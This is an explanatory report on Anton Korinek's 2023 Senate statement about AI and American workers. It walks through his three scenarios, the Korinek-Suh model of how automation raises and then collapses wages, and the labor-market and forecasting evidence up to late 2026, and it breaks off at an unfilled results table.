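# Anton Korinek's 2023 Senate statement on AI and the workforce: wages, jobs and policy with and without AGI

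## What did Korinek tell the Senate in November 2023?

Anton Korinek's *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023) is a five-page written statement to the US Senate about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to American jobs and incomes. Korinek, an economist, submitted it on November 1, 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. He describes three futures. In one, AI changes work much as steam and electricity did. In the other two, it becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), either in 20 years or within five. He defines AGI as AI that can match all the cognitive capabilities of humans. He asks the senators to prepare for all three futures because he thinks each has a real chance of happening, and he fears that today's institutions would leave most people poor in the two with AGI.

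### The AI Insight Forums

Korinek's statement was for the AI Insight Forums, a series of nine private meetings held from September 13 to December 6, 2023. According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised the forums that June because he thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow a way for Congress to learn about AI. He hosted them with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, count more than 150 experts among their guests; Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, puts the number at 165.

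The hosts kept the public and the press out of the forums, whereas witnesses at a normal hearing testify in public and take questions from the committee's members. Any senator could attend, but only the four hosts could ask questions, MeriTalk reported. The working group wanted the guests to challenge one another candidly, with the senators as moderators. Critics disliked the secrecy, and disliked even more that the first guest list leaned heavily on technology executives such as Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, defended the closed doors to Lazzaro, saying that nobody was performing for the cameras because there were none.

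Korinek spoke at the third forum, on the workforce. Miller lists fifteen guests, including five from labor unions and four from companies (Microsoft, Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard). Korinek was one of several policy economists, along with Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, set aside one hour for the risks to workers and one for the opportunities, or about eight minutes per guest if no senator spoke. The audience for the day's forums was mostly staff because senators had votes on a spending package, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023). Korinek's written statement is therefore the better source for his case.

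Schumer opened with the question he said people were asking, "will AI take my job?", and compared AI to globalization, which had made the country richer while eliminating millions of jobs that Congress was slow to replace. Two hours later, Schumer (2023) concluded in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* that the country needed guardrails against displacement, money for science and engineering education, and immigration rules that keep foreign talent in the country. These proposals assume that people will keep earning their living by working, while Korinek's statement is largely about what to do if they can't.

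Korinek was then a professor of economics at the University of Virginia, with a joint appointment at its Darden School of Business, and led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. He first studied financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, on leave from Virginia, to lead research on how AI could transform the economy. He wrote the Senate statement before taking that job, but his later scenarios were written while he worked for a company that sells AI.

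### The premises

Korinek opens his statement with the AI Safety Summit in Britain, which began on the day of the forum. He writes that making AI safe is important "but not enough", and that the workforce needs to be prepared too. His first reason is that AI may reverse a pattern of the past fifty years, in which technology mostly raised the earnings of people with more education and left others behind. Economists call this skill-biased technological change. The standard advice was therefore to study longer, and those who followed it benefited.

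Generative AI, which writes text and computer code, takes over cognitive work, meaning work that people do mainly by thinking and communicating, such as programming, management and office work, whereas assembly lines and factory robots took over physical tasks. It therefore affects more educated workers the most, and Korinek cites research that ranks programmers among the most affected. Workers who are affected are not necessarily replaced. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine may perform, and a programmer who hands some tasks to a machine may get more done on the rest.

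Korinek then discusses the speed of progress. The computing power that developers use to train the leading AI systems had quadrupled every year for more than a decade. Over the same period, researchers found better algorithms, which achieved more with the same amount of computing. Together, Korinek writes, these gains had increased the "effective" computing power behind the most advanced systems about tenfold a year. (The two figures imply that better algorithms contributed a factor of about 2.5.) Ten years at that rate is a ten-billionfold increase. He thought the trend was highly likely to continue for at least several more years.

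Korinek is frank that nobody knows what a tenfold increase will enable an AI system to do. His figures measure only what goes into training. He comes closest to linking the two when he notes that leading systems became useful for a wide range of cognitive tasks at roughly the time when their computational complexity approached estimates for the human brain, adding that "perhaps it is no coincidence". He offers this as a suggestion, and the statement doesn't rely on it much.

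His third premise, which holds whatever AI turns out to do, is that technology determines how much a country can produce and institutions determine who receives it. He said that blue-collar workers in the American heartland fell behind over four decades of progress however hard they worked, and that "cognitive workers may be next in line". If AI makes the country richer and much of the population poorer, Korinek would blame the country's economic institutions and worry about the survival of its democracy.

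National income is divided between workers, whose part economists call the labor share, and the owners of capital, which means goods used in production, such as machines, buildings and computing hardware. Korinek expects AGI to shrink the labor share while making total income vastly larger. Even a fraction of the new wealth could leave displaced workers better off. But they would have to receive it through something other than wages, and most Americans have no other way to receive it.

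None of this was visible in the job market of 2023. Korinek calls that year a "honeymoon period" because AI was helping cognitive workers get more done, few had lost their jobs to it, and businesses were still working out how to use it. He says the period might last a while and bring growth that benefits nearly everyone, but warns that it could end abruptly as more capable systems arrive and employers find that software that used to help their staff can now replace them. Better AI was also making robots more capable, so manual workers were at risk too.

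### Why scenarios and not a forecast

Korinek reports that a growing number of AI experts expected machines to be able to do all cognitive work soon. He mainly cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who left Google in the spring of 2023 and said that AI might become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that Hinton had earlier thought this could take up to 50 years, and that he offered the new range tentatively. In November 2026 he expected it to happen in three to ten years, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Amar Ujala. In calendar years, his range moved from 2028–2043 to 2029–2036.

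Korinek puts skeptics on the other side, including some economists who have studied earlier waves of innovation. They point out that for two hundred years, the economy has created new jobs whenever machines took the old ones. Korinek accepts this history but replies that every new job so far has recombined abilities humans already had, and that people moved into the new jobs because machines lacked some of those abilities. A machine with all of them would be as good as a person at the new jobs too.

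That reply applies only if machines acquire all human abilities. Two centuries of evidence show what happens when machines acquire some of them, but there is no evidence of what happens when they acquire all of them, because they never have. In 2023 experts flatly disagreed about whether and when they would, and Korinek did not claim to settle the question. Rather than stake the country's policy on one side's forecast, he proposed describing several futures in enough detail for officials to judge whether existing programs would cope with each.

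### The three scenarios

| Scenario | Date | What AI can do | Effect on jobs | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | None given | Automates a range of tasks, as steam and electricity did | New opportunities for the workers affected; possible gains for the whole workforce | Higher productivity |
| Baseline | 20 years on, about November 2043 | Reaches human level across all work tasks | Fundamental disruption | "Turbo-charged", as machines produce without human input |
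| Aggressive | Within five years, by November 2028 | Performs all cognitive work | The starkest disruption, with white-collar workers displaced well before blue-collar ones | Not described separately |

The two AGI dates match the ends of Hinton's range, though Korinek doesn't say he took them from it. Most possible futures lie between the scenarios, and a case such as AGI in 2033 has no row of its own.

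In the aggressive scenario, Korinek thinks AI would probably displace white-collar workers such as accountants significantly faster than blue-collar workers such as plumbers, because software would reach human level before robots did. This is an awkward prospect for a government that has spent decades urging young people toward college and office careers. Even in the historical scenario, he expects AI to raise the value of trade skills relative to cognitive ones.

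The table also shows that the statement uses "AGI" inconsistently. In the baseline scenario, machines match people at all work tasks by 2043, presumably including physical ones, whereas in the aggressive scenario they have mastered only cognitive work by 2028, and robots take some years longer to catch up.

Korinek gives each scenario a probability of "at least 10 percent" and adds that he is highly uncertain. These minimums add up to 30 percent, leaving 70 percent unassigned. If all of that went to the historical scenario, its probability would be 80 percent. If it went to the two AGI scenarios, their combined probability would be 90 percent. His statement is therefore consistent with thinking AGI rather unlikely or nearly certain. He uses "baseline" for a case of steady advance against which to compare a faster one, and he never calls it the most likely of the three.

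This claim is so loose that it is nearly useless as a forecast, but it is enough to support his case for preparing early. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that machines will do all cognitive work within five years, and if a system for supporting people without wages takes years to build, then waiting for certainty means starting too late. He therefore asks for preparations that cost little in the historical scenario and can grow in the others. He mentions universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a work or income test, and universal basic capital (UBC), which would give everyone an ownership stake that pays a share of capital income. For now he recommends only a "seed UBI", a very small universal payment that can grow automatically if AI displaces labor. Hendrick highlights the seed UBI and the three scenarios in *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor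 Urges Scenario Planning*, his report for the Darden School.

### The same scenarios for the IMF's readers

A month later, Korinek (2023) presented the three scenarios again in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in *Finance & Development*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The dates are the same and the probabilities are nearly the same, with each scenario now given a "greater than 10 percent" chance. He renames the historical scenario "traditional, business as usual". He now describes computing power for training as doubling every six months, which is the same rate as the earlier fourfold growth per year.

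The largest addition is an account of why the experts disagree. Korinek arranges all the tasks that people can do from simple to complex. On one view, the range has no upper limit, so people can keep moving on to harder tasks as machines take over the simpler ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. On the other view, the brain is a computing device with biological limits, so there is a most complex task that a human can do, and machines that keep improving will eventually reach it. The first view leads to business as usual and the second to AGI. This explains the disagreement much more clearly than the Senate statement does, but it doesn't resolve it. Even if human abilities have a limit, that wouldn't show how soon machines will reach it, so Korinek has to assume either 20 years or five.

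Korinek now describes the aggressive scenario as the baseline, on a shorter timeline that ends with AGI able to perform all human work tasks. He no longer includes the point he made to the Senate that white-collar workers would be displaced first, during a period when software is ahead of robotics. The Senate version is more useful for anyone planning for 2028.

Korinek adapts his advice to his audience. He tells finance ministries and central banks that AGI would affect monetary policy, financial regulation and development strategy as well as welfare programs. To judge which scenario is unfolding, he advises them to watch how AI systems score on tests of work tasks, how much money flows into AI, how widely firms adopt it and, eventually, the statistics on productivity and jobs. He wants teams of experts to regularly revise the probability of each scenario as this evidence comes in.

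He also showed the magazine's readers a set of curves that the senators did not get, from an economic model he was developing with the economist Donghyun Suh. In the two AGI scenarios, output grows much faster than in business as usual. Surprisingly, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, and in the AGI scenarios they plummet only as the economy comes close to AGI. Korinek warns against reading the curves as predictions, since regulation, shortages of chips or a preference for human judges and priests could all slow the change. But if their shape is right, a government could not tell from a few years of rising pay which scenario it was in.

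## Why would wages rise without AGI and collapse with it?

Korinek argues that wages depend on whether any necessary work is left that only people can do. While some is left, better machines make people more productive at it, and employers bid up their pay. Once none is left, workers compete directly with machines and can't earn more than the machines cost to run. In the Senate statement, Korinek mainly argues the second case, in a single paragraph. He and Donghyun Suh put both cases into a formal model, published in March 2024, in which wages can also collapse while people still have work that no machine can do.

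### The price of a replacement

Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and new software does the same work for $2 an hour. No firm would have a reason to pay her more than $2, because any firm could buy the software instead. Korinek applies this reasoning to whole classes of workers. If AI can do all cognitive work at a lower cost than people, he expects pay for that work to fall toward the cost of running the AI. If robots later extend this to virtually all jobs, everyone else's wages would fall too. He doesn't estimate the operating cost, so his argument doesn't show how far wages would fall.

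Korinek expects some demand for human workers to remain. Consumers may prefer humans for certain services, such as law-making. Society may also reserve jobs for people, for ethical reasons or to keep better control of AI. He calls it "questionable" whether there would be enough of these jobs to keep wages at their current level, but gives no figures.

The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would last. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. He thinks enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, at a price. This argument doesn't apply to jobs that the law reserves for people, however good the machine is.

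### The objection from history

Two other guests at the forum told the senators that fears of mass unemployment were misplaced. Strain (2023) argues that when technology lets workers produce more per hour, firms compete harder for them, wages rise, the workers spend more, and businesses need more staff to serve them. He points out that the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and industrial robots all arrived within five decades, with no upward trend in American unemployment. He adds that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

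The other guest was Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Atkinson (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, blames the fear on the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He argues that if an insurer automates its claims processing, some staff lose their jobs, but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums and spend the savings, which creates jobs elsewhere. American productivity has risen about sevenfold since 1900, and unemployment is no higher now.

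Much of this evidence is about the number of jobs, whereas Korinek's argument is about pay. The accountant in his example could stay employed at $2 an hour, and the fall in her pay would not show up in the unemployment rate. Strain's case addresses Korinek's argument only where it claims that technology makes workers more valuable to firms. That claim is true if the technology does part of a job and leaves the worker to do more of the rest.

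Atkinson also attacked the operating-cost argument, or something close to it, in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, written after the forum. He rejected an unnamed panelist's claim that using capital to eliminate work pushes the price of labor below the price of capital. He replied that labor markets, not employers, set wages. If he halved his analysts' pay, they would leave for the Brookings Institution or the American Enterprise Institute. This is a good answer as long as rival think tanks need analysts. If Brookings can also get the analysis from software, it will offer analysts less too, and the market wage will fall.

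Korinek replied that new jobs only recombine existing human abilities. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. The job is new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people already did. Strain's 60 percent figure is compatible with this because it counts new kinds of job, not new abilities.

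So the disagreement is over whether machines will acquire all of those abilities. Atkinson thinks there are vastly more things AI cannot do than it can, such as fighting fires, repairing plumbing, teaching children and legislating. He argues against AGI within five years by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such expectations to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that warp drives are around the corner. Brooks wrote that in 2015, about much weaker systems.

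### Tasks, machines and scarce workers

Korinek and Suh include both sides in one model. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and they break work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. They rank all tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. This often differs from how hard a task feels. Walking over uneven ground takes a machine a lot of computing, and adding up a spreadsheet takes almost none.

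As computing power grows, the frontier of automation moves up this ranking of tasks. People and machines can both do the tasks below the frontier, but only people can do those above it. The share of tasks below the frontier is Φ (phi). If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, Φ approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. If there is a limit, Φ reaches 100 percent on a definite date, which marks the arrival of AGI.

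Tasks are also complements, meaning that the economy needs all of them and that more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. A restaurant can't make up for missing waiters by cooking more meals. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily such swaps work, and Korinek and Suh assume that it is below 1. In their simulations they set it at 0.5, as do Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, who also let automation create new tasks for people. At that value, output while workers are scarce is

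Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor and A is the general level of technology.

Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. When more tasks are automated, plentiful machines replace scarce workers in those tasks, which raises output and makes all the remaining human work more valuable. This pushes wages up through the mechanism Strain describes, which Korinek and Suh call the productivity effect. But the displaced workers also crowd into fewer tasks, so each worker adds less to output, which pushes wages down. Korinek and Suh call this the displacement effect.

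Labor stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

which says that each automated task has more capital behind it than each human task has labor. Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully absorb. Firms put the surplus to work on tasks that machines can do as well, and there a unit of labor is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital. Both earn A. This is the operating-cost argument again, but it now takes effect before machines can do everything. The threshold depends only on K/L and not on σ, so even strongly complementary tasks don't protect wages once the economy crosses it.

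A small example shows the whole path, using Korinek and Suh's formulas and our own illustrative numbers: σ = 0.5, A = 1, one unit of labor and four units of capital. Output is then Y = 1/[Φ²/4 + (1 − Φ)²] and the wage is w = Y²(1 − Φ)².

| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
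| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks at about 2.62, when machines can do 55 percent of tasks. At 80 percent the economy reaches the threshold, since 0.8/0.2 = 4, and further automation changes neither output nor wages. By then the wage has fallen more than 60 percent from its peak, even though only people can do the remaining fifth of tasks.

The fall can be much steeper. In a case Korinek and Suh consider with ten units of capital per unit of labor and stronger complementarity (σ = 0.2), wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Starting at about 83 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent. Anyone extrapolating from the years before the peak would predict rapid wage growth.

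In the table the last wage equals the first, which is true of the model in general. Workers end up earning what they would with no automation at all, and the collapse is a fall from the higher wages that automation had brought. This helps explain a result from Restrepo that seems to contradict Korinek. Restrepo agrees that wages would settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker and that the labor share would approach zero, but he proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. However, the economy he uses for comparison has no computing in it. American workers' wages today depend partly on a great deal of capital that other people own, and a zone without AGI would have to rent that capital or do without it.

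### The race with capital

The table holds capital at four units, but an economy that automates will also build more machines. With nine units of capital, 80 percent automation gives output of 9 and a wage of 3.24, above anything in the table. More machines make labor for the remaining human tasks relatively scarcer, so whether wages rise depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. With unlimited capital, the wage in this example would be 10,000 at 99 percent automation. At 100 percent it is 1, however much capital there is, because no tasks are left that only humans can do.

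Korinek and Suh simulate the race four times. Each run starts with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income, and a household decides how much to save.

The business-as-usual scenario corresponds to the statement's historical scenario. In it, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages roughly keep pace.

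In the scenario where AGI arrives in 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If AGI arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three years. By the model's formulas, wages in both scenarios end at about 36 percent of their starting level.

In the fourth run, a bout of automation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, such as cognitive work, but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year run, because the economy hasn't had time to build enough capital to keep workers scarce. Around year nine it has built enough, and wages start growing again. AGI never arrives in this run, so wages can collapse even without it.

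The fourth run arguably best matches the aggressive scenario that Korinek described to the senators, in which machines do all cognitive work by 2028 while robots lag behind. The five-year simulation automates physical work on the same schedule as cognitive work. If robots do lag, it matters a great deal how long the tail of unautomated tasks lasts. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds costly physical tasks to Restrepo's framework and finds that people could keep doing them for a long time, which would preserve a positive labor share. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) is less encouraging. When tasks are complements, production shifts toward the work people do, on which AI has little data. That work generates the missing data, AI learns from it, and wages stagnate in the long run.

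Even if there are always more tasks that only humans can do, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest when the human-only share of tasks shrinks by 9 percent a year. Beyond that pace their growth slows, and above 18 percent a year they collapse. Both thresholds depend on the parameters. The 18 percent figure comes from assuming that a unit of capital, once it needs no workers, produces half its own value in output every year. Korinek and Suh call the parameters standard, but nobody has observed an economy where capital needs no workers.

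It is also uncertain whether the United States has passed the point where more automation lowers wages. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with an economy that is 61 percent automated. By their formulas, wages peak at about 58 percent for that economy's stock of capital, so the first wage gains must come from new investment. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) instead estimates that further automation would still raise average American wages, though it could lower them in some sectors.

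How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that firms replace workers gradually as they acquire enough of it, and total wages never fall during the transition. If the computing power is already available but the software isn't, pay can drop as soon as a new application works. Meanwhile, people whose jobs happen to be automated last may earn large premiums through luck.

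### What could hold wages up, or pull them down sooner

Korinek and Suh return to the jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priest and judge, which they call "nostalgic" jobs. If there are enough of these, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. To measure how much output would be lost by keeping labor scarce, they imagine a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth in the 20-year scenario. The government doesn't need to intervene until year 14. After that it holds back more and more automation, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost 100 percent of what it could have produced.

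This strengthens Korinek's doubt in the statement, because reserving jobs for people can sustain wages, but only on a scale that becomes enormously expensive. The reservations might not last, either. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people could become hard to defend. Restrepo is more pessimistic about pay in jobs that people keep because automating them isn't worth the computing power. Those jobs survive because they already have too many workers, and their wages stay capped while the economy grows.

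Automated research would instead push wages up, even after a collapse. If AI speeds up science, the general level of technology, A, rises, and workers never earn less than A. In this version of the model, output goes to infinity in finite time. That won't happen in a real economy, but the floor under wages would rise even without such extreme growth.

Fixed resources such as land and minerals worsen the outlook for wages. Korinek and Suh rerun their business-as-usual scenario with 10 percent of income going to a resource in fixed supply. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 labor is no longer scarce, even though human tasks never run out. Each additional machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, so investment slows and capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation. They expect research to raise growth and scarce resources to eventually limit it, but they don't model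 the two together. Their statement that wages rise without AGI therefore holds only if capital can keep growing.

### Whose income falls

In the basic model, one representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When automation in the example rises from 60 to 80 percent, the wage falls from 2.56 to 1, but the household's total income rises from 4 to 5 because it collects what the machines earn. A worker who owned no capital, whom the model does not include, would lose 61 percent of her income in the same economy.

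In an extension of the model, workers have different levels of skill. A shrinking group at the top may then earn more and more, while everyone whose skills machines have matched earns only A. This split might not show up in averages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

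Neither version of Korinek and Suh's model separates people who own no capital from people who own a lot, so the model alone doesn't imply the "mass impoverishment" Korinek warned the senators about. That outcome also requires that most people live on wages, as they do in the United States, and that nothing replaces the income they lose when wages fall.

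## Which scenario does the evidence fit so far?

As of December 2026, the evidence on AI's capabilities and the evidence from the job market support different scenarios. AI has improved so quickly that some forecasters think Korinek's aggressive scenario could arrive before its deadline of November 2028. Yet American unemployment is lower than a year ago, much as one would expect in the historical scenario. The clearest signs of trouble are among people in their early twenties who are starting out in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. These findings could all be consistent, according to a model that Korinek and four colleagues published in September 2026, because people still use AI for so little of their work that even a transformative technology would have little visible effect yet.

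### Capabilities and the 2028 deadline

AI systems could solve 4.4 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent a year later, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Forecasters have since paid more attention to the length of the coding tasks AI can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes these measurements. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is a six- to eightfold increase each year.

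The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines automated coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that its dates moved only slightly earlier in August.

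The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

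AI research is only one kind of cognitive work, and the aggressive scenario requires AI to do all of it. The group's members also forecast something closer to that scenario, giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, ten months ahead of Korinek's deadline. In 2023 he gave the aggressive scenario at least a 10 percent chance. If the group is roughly right, the probability is now several times that minimum.

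There are reasons to discount the forecast. It relies heavily on one estimate about one company, for which METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. Their earlier scenario, AI 2027, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measured progress running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

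Geoffrey Hinton's latest range, 2029 to 2036, begins just after the earlier of Korinek's two AGI dates. It ends seven years before the later one, the baseline scenario's 2043, which now looks late even by Hinton's more cautious estimate.

### The job market as a whole

Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the group Korinek expected AI to affect most, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

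These figures make the job market look better than it is. Employment fell by about 120,000 over the year, and unemployment came down only because the labor force shrank by about a million. Bill Adams, a bank economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), points to an aging workforce and to immigration. The decline doesn't seem to come from office workers giving up looking for work, since the share of adults in the labor force has barely moved since January.

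Pay is weaker, with average hourly earnings up 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation ran near 4 percent. An hour's pay therefore bought about 1 percent less than a year earlier. In Korinek and Suh's model, real pay falls once wages pass their peak, but a year of high inflation can also cause it to fall. The labor share also hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Korinek predicted a decline, but the share had already been falling for decades before generative AI.

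### Young workers in exposed occupations

A sharper test compares occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this with monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In November 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which has data through June, the gap is 19 percent. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not letting more of them go. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no evidence of widespread job losses.

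The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for people, while employment is flat or rising where it mainly helps them, which fits the task models. The gap persists when the three economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. They call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

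Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left school, and compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because new graduates always push unemployment up in those months. The group's unemployment rate did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

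Both results could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides some evidence of this. For new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because these graduates shifted to lower-paying sectors. An average over all recent graduates would understate a loss concentrated in some majors.

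Researchers disagree about pay as well. The Stanford group finds that employers have adjusted the number of jobs, not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds the reverse. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, sorted by how much people actually used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for the work. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The paper estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

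The Apollo results don't fit Korinek's expectation that educated workers would be hit hardest. Wage growth declined by 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and showed no significant change among top earners. However, high pay is hard to track in some surveys. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects the returns to education and experience, uses Current Population Survey data that cap the highest earnings. The cap applies to 11.5 percent of observations in highly exposed occupations and only 0.7 percent in less exposed ones. If someone's pay drops but stays above the cap, the data show no change.

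Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economists, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more in the jobs where people use Claude to automate the most tasks than in less exposed jobs. No occupation in the Labor Department's database had Claude handling all its tasks, and McCrory expected no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this assessment with a May 2025 warning from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so McCrory's figures don't yet refute the warning.

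### Korinek's new scenarios for 2030

McCrory also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter. All five work at or with Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see AI's effects. They used Claude to help with research and writing.

Korinek and colleagues keep the task-based approach of the 2024 model but let AI take over only cognitive work. They treat the 62 percent of workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations as exposed to AI and all other workers as unexposed. People who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in unexposed occupations, and are unemployed until they find one. The three scenarios differ mainly in six inputs.

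| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: how often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task instead of assisting a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
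| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group, compared with one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work that involves AI. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work in them, so the share is about 1.4 percent. That would largely explain why job statistics show little effect from AI. By 2030, the share reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires not only a leap in capability but also a sixfold rise in adoption in three and a half years.

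The last three inputs determine how much a given amount of AI hurts workers. The rate of one new task for every two automated ones roughly matches the US record from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks. The search figure of 17 percent comes from how often unemployed people change groups in normal times. Korinek and colleagues lower it in the other two scenarios because managers and professionals rarely switch to manual work, and because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once.

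They compare each outcome with a "no-AI path", the same economy growing at 2 percent a year without AI.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
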